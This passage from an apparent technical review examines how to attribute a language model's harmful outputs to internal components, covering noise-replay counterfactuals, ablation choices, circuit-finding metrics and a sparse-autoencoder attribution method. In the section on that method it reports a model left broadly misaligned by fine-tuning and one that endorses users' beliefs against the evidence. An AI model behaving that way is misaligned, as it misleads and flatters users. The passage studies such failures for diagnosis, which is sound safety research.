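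With the component, the rate of harm is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. Without it, the rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 50% = 45.5%, so the component is worth having. But 45 of every 95 remaining harmful answers, or 47%, began with a hedged opening. On the path view, there is a good case that the component is a cause of most of these, because it pushed the model toward the opening that the harmful text followed, even though that opening, like the branch in the golf example, was unlikely to lead to this result.

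Of 1,000 answers produced with the component, 95 are harmful. Since there are only two kinds of opening, if Gumbel-max is applied to them, removing the component leaves every direct opening direct. It also turns 800 of the 900 hedged openings into direct ones. Of the 45 harmful answers that began with a hedge, 40 would have begun directly. If the model draws new continuations for these 40 independently of the old ones, half will be harmless. The other 55 harmful answers keep their openings and, since the component affects nothing else, their continuations. So 20 of the 95 harmful answers, or about 21%, depended on the component.

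This percentage depends on how one treats the continuations. If the model also redraws them for the 55 answers whose openings did not change, about 30 more answers become harmless and the share rises to 52%. But those 30 changed because of the new draw and would have changed just as often with the component in place. One could instead carry over the randomness in the continuations too, treating "harmful" and "harmless" as the two outcomes of a stable rule. Because a direct opening makes harm more likely than a hedged one, all 40 answers whose openings changed would have stayed harmful, and the share falls to zero.

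The independent draw seems the most reasonable of the three for the 40 answers whose openings changed. Once two answers have begun differently, the noise used to sample the fortieth token of one has no obvious connection with the fortieth token of the other. Independence is still an assumption, though, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

### Replaying the noise in language models

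In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They built a Gumbel-max sampler that saves the state of the random number generator at each token, so it can reproduce the noise later. In one test, Llama wrote a sad story about a Captain Lyra. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, an apparently irrelevant edit, and reused the noise. The next two sentences stayed the same apart from a few words at the end, but the story then diverged and Maeve was reunited with her lost love.

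They also took the models' answers to 2,000 questions and replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, in a separate run, one in the second half. The text after the replacement stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise. Reusing the noise preserved less of the original with inverse-CDF sampling than with Gumbel-max, but still more than new noise did. Chatzi and colleagues warn that stability can fail if the sampler considers only the most probable tokens, as samplers often do. If ablation removes a token from that set, the sampler cannot choose it, however much the noise favours it.

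The same method can reveal individual effects that a comparison of groups would miss. Llama generated census records in which men and women had the same median income. When Chatzi and colleagues switched the sex in each record and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

These experiments changed the text, while *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) changed the model, which is closer to ablating a component. The method also works on text for which nobody saved the noise. It draws a total of logit plus noise for the token that appeared, draws a lower total for every other token, and subtracts the logits to recover noise that could have produced the text. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible alternatives.

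In one experiment, researchers edited GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris and replayed them through the edited model. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the new versions and Paris in the other 45.4%, so the edit had a clear average effect but left the location unchanged in nearly half of the sentences. The edit also affected unrelated text. When sentences began with words from Wikipedia, the original and edited models' versions differed by 10 to 15% in edit distance, and other interventions, such as steering, caused larger changes. The differences accumulate because each altered token changes the context for the next.

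*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* points out that replaying the noise has a drawback, because it always makes the original token more probable than a fresh draw would. In the three-token example, the harmful token has a 30% probability without the component on a fresh draw, but 83% when we replay the noise that produced it with the component. This is reasonable as long as the token means the same thing in both runs, but after a different opening, the same word might continue a refusal instead of a harmful answer.

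The token-level replay that *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises is still useful for estimating averages. Coupling the random draws changes neither model's rate, so it cannot change the average effect, but it can reduce the number of runs a researcher needs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared models that shared their random noise and reached the same conclusions on benchmarks with up to 75% fewer samples. However, when a strong model judged pairs of answers, the win rates differed between shared and separate noise. A developer who compares a model with its ablated version could expect the same reduction in samples, but would need to be careful with pairwise results.

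### Resampling the steps of an argument

Another line of work does not use a coupling. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can cut this text off at any sentence and have the model continue from there many times. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses these reruns to measure how much each sentence matters to the final answer. Redrawing a sentence can mislead, because the model often writes nearly the same thing again. The paper therefore also calculates a "counterfactual importance", which uses only the reruns where the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.

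*Thought Branches* (2025) defines this importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of final answers, one from runs with a different sentence and one from runs with the original. It also measures resilience, which is the number of times a researcher has to intervene to keep a sentence's content from reappearing later. Deleting resilient content once may change nothing even if the answer relies on it, as with a component that has a backup. The paper therefore also measures importance in runs where the content never reappears.

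In the example of hedged openings, resampling would show that harmful answers follow 5% of hedged openings and 50% of direct ones. This is good evidence that hedging makes harmful answers less likely. But an investigator can't use it to determine whether a particular harmful answer that followed a hedged opening would have been harmless after a direct one, because each rerun uses new noise.

### Whether the sampler's code settles the matter

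One could argue that the couplings are unnecessary because a real sampler is a program. If its random numbers come from a deterministic generator, the code and the generator's saved state determine what it would have drawn had the probabilities been different. An engineer could restore that state, ablate the component and see what the sampler draws. Restoring only the generator's starting seed may not be enough because, as Chatzi and colleagues note, a rerun that starts from a longer prompt no longer matches each token position with its original random numbers.

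This settles what that system would have done, but it may not settle what the component caused. If the program uses inverse-CDF sampling, an engineer could renumber the vocabulary and rearrange the weights to match without changing any probability. In the three-token example, the component could then go from causing every harmful output to causing none. Few people would accept that the order of the vocabulary determines whether a safety component was at fault.

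On the alternative view, there is no fact about the single draw beyond the probabilities. If the sampler used a truly random physical source, there would be no state to restore, and this view would be hard to avoid. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model's probabilities don't determine the sampling mechanism. They show that Gumbel noise is the only choice if each token's total is its logit plus independent noise from the same distribution, but they defend that assumption mainly by citing its long use in research on human decisions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles the original, which is sensible but leaves the degree of resemblance up to the user.

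On the view that only the probabilities matter, the harmful output in the three-token case occurred despite the component, which lowered the chance of harm from 30% to 15%. Beebee's objection to "despite" in deterministic cases does not apply here, because the chance of harm on this prompt was neither 0 nor 1. Changing the sampler can change the but-for verdict but not this description.

The probabilities are therefore the better basis for attributing harm to a component, and a single percentage for dependence needs to be reported with the coupling used to calculate it. The saved state is more useful for reconstructing an incident, because it shows what the deployed system would have produced after a proposed repair. Saving it takes only a few integers per token, but a developer has to do so while the model is running. If the state wasn't saved, an investigator can later recover only noise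 that might have produced the output.

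## How circuit-finding methods score components that lower an output

To decide which components to test by comparing a model with and without them, researchers use automated methods that search the model for a circuit. Researchers choose a set of prompts, and the method scores every component or connection by its effect on the output, averages the scores and keeps the parts that score highest. A component that lowers the rate of harmful outputs can be dropped at any of these steps, or be kept with the wrong sign on its score.

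The component can look purely protective before scoring begins, because researchers often discard prompts on which the model fails. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, first tested their method on sentences about the years in which wars began and ended, and used only those that GPT-2 Small completed with a valid year. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) excluded prompts on which the same model barely preferred the right answer in a task about categories of words. This filtering is sensible for explaining something a model usually does. But a researcher who applied it to refusal in the example of 1,000 dangerous prompts would discard the 40 that gave harmful outputs, including the 10 on which the component caused the harm. On the remaining 960, the component prevents harm 70 times and otherwise makes no difference.

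### The value that replaces the component

Researchers use at least three kinds of ablation besides zero and mean ablation, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines them. Resample ablation replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt drawn at random, while counterfactual ablation uses its activity on a matched variant of the same prompt, such as a sentence with different names. Optimal ablation uses the constant that least reduces the model's performance.

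The choice of ablation can change the sign of an effect, as the earlier case of mean ablation showed. Suppose a feature with activity $a$ pushes toward refusal, and the harmful token's logit exceeds the refusal token's by $D = 3 - 2a$. On one prompt, $a = 1$, so $D = 1$ and greedy decoding gives the harmful answer.

| Source of the replacement | Replacement activity | $D$ after replacement | Effect of the feature on $D$ | Single-case effect |
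|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| A harmless prompt | 0.2 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| The mean over dangerous prompts | 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Another dangerous prompt | 2.5 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

The measured effect changes sign because some replacement values are below the feature's actual activity and others are above it. The feature made the harmful answer less likely than if it had been inactive, but it was less active than it usually is on dangerous prompts, and too weak to prevent the answer.

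Zero ablation avoids this confusion but can disturb the rest of the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components read from and write to the same residual stream, so removing even an irrelevant one can push later components outside their normal range. In that paper, zero ablation required keeping more components to preserve the model's performance. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found better circuits with counterfactual ablation than with mean or optimal ablation. They had expected this because they also evaluated the circuits with counterfactual ablation.

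A sign error of this kind has occurred in a real model, GPT-2 Small, where head 0.10 helps with the naming task by detecting that "John" occurs twice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) altered the second "John" and then restored one head at a time to its original activity. Restoring head 0.10 appeared to make the model worse when they had added random noise to the vector that represents the name, but not when they had replaced the name with "Mary". They suspect that the noise broke the head's normal behaviour, because the head reads the noisy vector almost directly. The noise also reduced the name movers' attention to the right name from 58% to 26%, and 21% went to the wrong name.

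Mueller and colleagues mention, as an argument for counterfactual ablation, that it gives a component only values it actually takes on some input. But a value that is normal for one component can still be abnormal in combination with the values of the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activity that always lies within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of the point $(r, 0)$ with the vertical position of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle. They also tested three common types of intervention on neural networks and found that all three produced activity outside the normal range.

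This does not always matter, because later layers may not be affected by the difference. Grant and colleagues construct a small network where it does. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. On real inputs from class A, either the first or the second unit is active, but never the third. To turn inputs from class B into class A, they add the average difference between the two classes. The network then classifies both kinds of B input as A. Although this seems to confirm that the average difference represents the class, one kind is classified as A only because the third unit becomes active. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others.

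If a model gives a harmful answer after researchers ablate a component, that component may not have been preventing harm. The ablation may have opened a route that the intact model never uses. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves activity from its normal range and repeat the intervention in different contexts. They also reduced the shift by penalizing unusual activity when they searched for the direction to change, but they warn that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden routes.

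### Probability, logits and loss

Researchers next have to choose a measure of the output. Suppose a component lowers the harmful token's logit by 2, and the only alternative is a refusal. The table shows how this changes three measures, for different probabilities of the harmful token without the component. Loss here is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the harmful token's probability.

| Probability without the component | Probability with it | Change in probability | Change in logit difference | Change in loss |
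|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | −0.9 points | −2 | +1.99 |
| 50% | 12% | −38 points | −2 | +1.43 |
| 99% | 93% | −6 points | −2 | +0.06 |

When a component lowers a harmful output's logit, the output's probability barely changes if the output was already unlikely, because a probability cannot fall below zero. The loss barely changes if the output was nearly certain. The logit difference changes by the same amount in both cases.

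Zhang and Nanda found this problem with the two heads that lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 Small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average across heads. After they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection was a drop of about 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it with this metric, but they detected both heads when they used the logit difference. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability, but still detected both using the logit difference.

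The problem also affects faster methods that estimate effects without running a separate ablation for every connection. Edge attribution patching uses the gradient of the chosen measure $M$, which indicates how quickly $M$ changes as a component's input changes. If $z$ is the actual activity sent along a connection and $z^*$ is its replacement, the estimated effect of the connection is

$$(z - z^*) \cdot \nabla M.$$

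(Some papers subtract in the opposite order.) With two possible tokens, the probability $p$ of one changes with the logit difference at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. So if researchers measure probability, prompts on which the model is confident contribute very little to any component's score.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it ignores components that raise both answers equally, such as a head that promotes every name. This can be a disadvantage in a study of harm, because a component that lowers the logits of "Sure" and "Sorry" by the same amount scores zero even if it makes a third response much more likely. The logit difference is also worse than probability for judging how much a suppressor matters, although it is better for finding one. In the first row of the table, the component prevents a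 harmful token in fewer than one in 100 samples, however large its effect on the logits.

### Effects that cancel in the average

Circuit-finding methods usually average each score over many prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as estimating a mean from a sample. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on individual sentences from the naming task. The effects varied so much between sentences that the paper describes a component's effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property. Faster approximations added more variation, and small changes to the data or settings led to very different circuits.

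Effects of opposite sign offset each other in the average, so its absolute value also understates how many outputs the component changes. In the 1,000-prompt example, the component changes 80 outputs, so the mean of the absolute values is 0.08, but the absolute value of the mean is only 0.06. If the component had caused harm on 40 prompts and prevented it on 40, the mean would be 0, while the mean of the absolute values would still be 0.08.

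Researchers who publish both numbers reveal what the average hides. For a rate-lowering component, let $N$ be the harm it prevents per prompt and $P$ the harm it causes. The mean of the absolute values is $N + P$, and the absolute value of the mean is $N - P$, so

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{mean of } |\tau| - |\text{mean of } \tau|\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.08 - 0.06) = 0.01,$$

or 10 prompts in 1,000. The calculation also works for effects on logits, in which case $P$ is the average size of the pushes toward harm, counting all other prompts as zero.

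A score's sign can also change because of noise. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the connections in two models on ten samples of prompts each. The sign of the average score differed between samples for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 Small on the naming task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers therefore resampled the data repeatedly and kept only connections whose average score reliably had the same sign.

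The filter removes unreliable scores, but it also removes connections whose large positive and negative effects balance. It also misses some components with mixed effects. In the 1,000-prompt example, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.9 percentage points, so an average of −6 points would almost never change sign between samples. The component would therefore count as reliably negative even though it causes harm on 10 prompts.

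Effects can cancel within a single prompt too. A connection operates at every token, and many methods add up its scores across the whole text. Suppose a connection lowers the harmful answer's logit by 2 at the name of a poison and raises it by 1.9 at the end of the prompt. The total is −0.1, so such a method would probably discard the connection.

To measure how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked connections in GPT-2 Small on the naming task in two ways. One ranking added up the absolute scores at every position, and the other added the signed scores within each sentence before taking the absolute value. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%. Rankings made with a single method on different subsets of the data differed on only 3.9%. They also found that adding across positions can favour a connection with small effects at many tokens over one with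 a large effect at a single token.

They solve this by scoring each position separately. On the sentences about years, the resulting circuits had far fewer connections and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. When texts differ in length, they label each stretch of text by its role, so that "war" in one sentence corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. Someone investigating harmful answers could similarly separate the dangerous request from the story around it.

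### Circuits that outperform the model

Researchers then rank the connections by average score to choose which to keep. Ranking by signed score puts connections that lower the output last, while ranking by absolute value can put a strong suppressor near the top. Mueller and colleagues consider both approaches valid, because some researchers want to know what promotes a behaviour and others want to explain everything that influences it.

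Their benchmark therefore has two measures, both based on a circuit's faithfulness. Let $m$ be a logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. Faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

It is 1 if the circuit prefers the answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they calculate $f$ for a series of circuits $\mathcal{C}_k$, which keep a share $k$ of the connections, and define

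$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components with a positive effect. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the full model.

Suppose four components contribute +4, +2, +1 and −3 to a harmful answer's lead over a refusal, and the lead is 0 without them. The full model's lead is then 4.

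| Components kept | Ranked by signed score | Faithfulness | Ranked by absolute value | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 1 | +4 | 1 |
| 2 | +4, +2 | 1.5 | +4, −3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | +4, +2, +1 | 1.75 | +4, −3, +2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | all | 1 | all | 1 |

The signed ranking has a simple average faithfulness of 1.31 over the four sizes, compared with 0.75 for the absolute ranking, so it does better on performance. The signed ranking does worse on closeness to the model, because its average distance from 1 is 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the absolute ranking. A circuit without the protective component prefers the harmful answer more strongly than the full model does.

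This also happens in real models. A full model scores 1 on CPR, but Nikankin and colleagues report about 2.5 for circuits in GPT-2 Small and more than 5 for circuits in Gemma-2 2B on the naming task. Averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits favored the right name several times as strongly as the full models did. A high CPR can therefore mean a method is good at leaving out suppressors.

CMD penalises such circuits, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it to compare methods on Llama 3.1. But a circuit can get a good CMD score without including the suppressors. In the table, the circuit with only the +4 component has a faithfulness of exactly 1, because the contributions of the three components it leaves out add up to zero. On another prompt, where the protective component contributed −8, the full model would refuse, but this circuit would still predict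 a harmful answer.

Ranking by absolute value can also include too many suppressors, as the table shows for two components. Nikankin and colleagues noticed this and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores, then filled the rest by absolute value. Combined with a better search for connected circuits, this slightly improved CMD on four of six combinations of model and task and made it worse on the other two. The best share differed between models and tasks.

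Whether researchers find a component depends on which behaviour they study as well as how they rank components. A protective component has a negative score when they look for the circuit behind harmful answers and a positive one when they look for the circuit behind refusals. If they look only for components that promote harmful answers, they will therefore tend to miss it, even if it is one of the strongest influences on those answers.

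Even the score of a fixed circuit depends on how researchers test it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, including the replacement value and whether researchers ablate whole components or single connections. No two of the published studies it compares make the same six choices. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can pass this looser test because of connections that are not part of it.

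### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes a strict test may be only one of many that would. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, there were over 500 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

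Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the problem persists in language models, even though these models have to do many things and networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations. In five Pythia models, they searched for the circuit that copies a token from earlier in the text, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, but circuits found with one kind of token generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

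A component's absence from a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections found in most of the repeats. This gives a more stable circuit, but it may leave out a component that matters on only a few prompts. It also doesn't determine what caused a particular output. Two circuits may each be sufficient for an answer, but causation under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition depends on what the components actually did when the model produced that answer.

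### OpenAI's attribution method for harmful responses

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) presents an OpenAI attribution method that needs only one model, from which researchers sample both harmful and acceptable responses to the same prompt. OpenAI's search for the assistant feature required two versions of a model, from before and after harmful training, and the features that change most between them may not cause the behaviour.

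Its definition of a cause is a version of the probability view for a single response. A feature has a causal role in a response $C$ if replacing its activity with the average would make $C$ less probable. Let $L$ be the loss on $C$, which rises as $C$ becomes less probable, and let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$. If $a_t$ is the model's activity at token $t$ of the prompt and $\bar{a}$ is the average activity over many prompts, the feature's own activity is $x = a_t \cdot d_i$ and its average is $\bar{x} = \bar{a} \cdot d_i$. Replacing the first value with the second changes the loss by

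$$L(\bar{x}) - L(x).$$

OpenAI typically uses about two million features, too many to test one by one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimate the effect from $g_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The score is high if the feature is more active than average and increasing its activity would make $C$ more probable. The gradient alone would also give high scores to features that could have caused the response but were not active. The score is a poor estimate if the gradient changes a lot between the feature's actual and average activity.

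Finally, they average the score over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the score for an acceptable response $C'$ to the same prompt, and average the result over many pairs. Since the prompt is the same, so is the activity, and only the gradients differ. For one pair, the paired score at each token is

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big),$$

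which estimates how much the feature raised the log probability of $C$ relative to $C'$.

They tried the method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information (35 pairs of responses), and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have (148 pairs). For each, they took the 100 features with the highest paired scores, weakened each feature in the misaligned model and strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved one. Another model graded the new responses. They compared these features with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned and well-behaved models. More of the features chosen by paired score changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

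The same feature came first in both lists. It responds to heated political argument, and strengthening it made the text provocative and extreme. In both experiments, it had the strongest effect of all the features tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40% when strengthened. This is good evidence that the feature can promote both behaviours. But the steering tests measured how often new responses were harmful, so they do not establish that any original response depended on it.

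The paired score can be positive for a feature that lowers the probability of the harmful response, as long as it lowers that of the acceptable response more. The earlier example can illustrate this if each outcome is treated as a complete response. In that example, a component lowers the chance of harm from 30% to 15%, and the alternatives are a refusal and a harmless off-topic answer.

| Response | Without the component | With it | Change in log probability |
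|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Harmful | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| Harmless but off-topic | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |

If the estimates were exact, pairing the harmful response with the off-topic one would give a score of −0.69 + 2.30 = +1.61, making the component look like a cause of harm. Pairing it with a refusal would give −0.69 − 1.39 = −2.08, making the component look protective. The intact model produces 16 refusals for every off-topic answer, so random pairs would average about −1.86. The misleading positive score would arise mainly if researchers did not count refusals as acceptable responses.

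A positive paired score still gives some useful information. The score is positive exactly when removing the component multiplies the probability of the acceptable response by more than that of the harmful one. Under counterfactual stability, this must hold if the same random draw could have given the acceptable response instead. The paired score therefore indicates which alternative the harmful response could have become. Researchers should also publish the unpaired score for the harmful response, which shows whether the component made harm more or less likely.

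Like the effect of an ablation, the unpaired score depends on the replacement value. A feature that pushes toward refusal gets a positive score for a harmful response if it is less active than average, because both factors in the formula then change sign. The average covers prompts of all kinds, so this is unlikely for a feature active only on dangerous requests. It is more likely for one active on most prompts, such as the feature for the helpful assistant. The method also scores only activity on the prompt, so it misses features that become active while the model writes its response.

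### What to report about one harmful output

These problems suggest a procedure for investigating a component's part in one harmful output.

1. Save the exact prompt, the output and the settings of the sampler, and state the rule for calling an output harmful.
2. Record the component's activity on the prompt, and choose at least two replacement values, such as zero and the mean over a stated set of prompts. Check whether either pushes later activity outside its normal range.
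3. Measure the average effect over a stated set that includes the model's failures. Report the mean of the absolute effects as well, or the number of prompts on which the component causes harm and the number on which it prevents it.
4. Run the prompt again with each replacement value. With greedy decoding, report the single-case effect and the change in the logit difference. With sampling, report the probability of harm with and without the component, and name the coupling if the report includes a figure for dependence.
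5. Measure the effect along each path with the other paths held at their actual values, and state whether the measurement starts from the intact or the ablated model. Repeat the ablation with possible backups frozen.

The results should stay separate because a single score can mislead. Suppose investigators examine two harmful answers from a model that uses greedy decoding. For the first, they suspect the refusal feature described earlier, for which $D = 3 - 2a$. For the second, they suspect a feature for dangerous topics, which can trigger refusal but also directly promotes harmful details. Refusal was inactive on that prompt with or without the feature, and $D = -1.4 + 1.4a$.

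| | Refusal feature | Dangerous-topic feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on dangerous prompts (zero ablation) | −6 points | −6 points |
| Activity on this prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Mean activity on dangerous prompts | 2 | 1.5 |
| Single-case effect (zero ablation) | 0 | +1 |
| Single-case effect (mean ablation) | +1 | 0 |
| Direct effect on $D$ (zero ablation) | −2 | +2.8 |
| Direct effect on $D$ (mean ablation) | +2 | +0.7 |

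The two features have the same average effect. An investigator who used only mean ablation would blame the refusal feature and clear the dangerous-topic feature, while one who used only zero ablation would do the opposite. Taken together, the results show that the refusal feature pushed against the harmful answer, but less strongly than usual, so a developer could try strengthening it. The dangerous-topic feature helped produce the harmful answer and would have done so even at its average activity. A developer could try removing its direct influence on the answer while keeping its connection to refusal.
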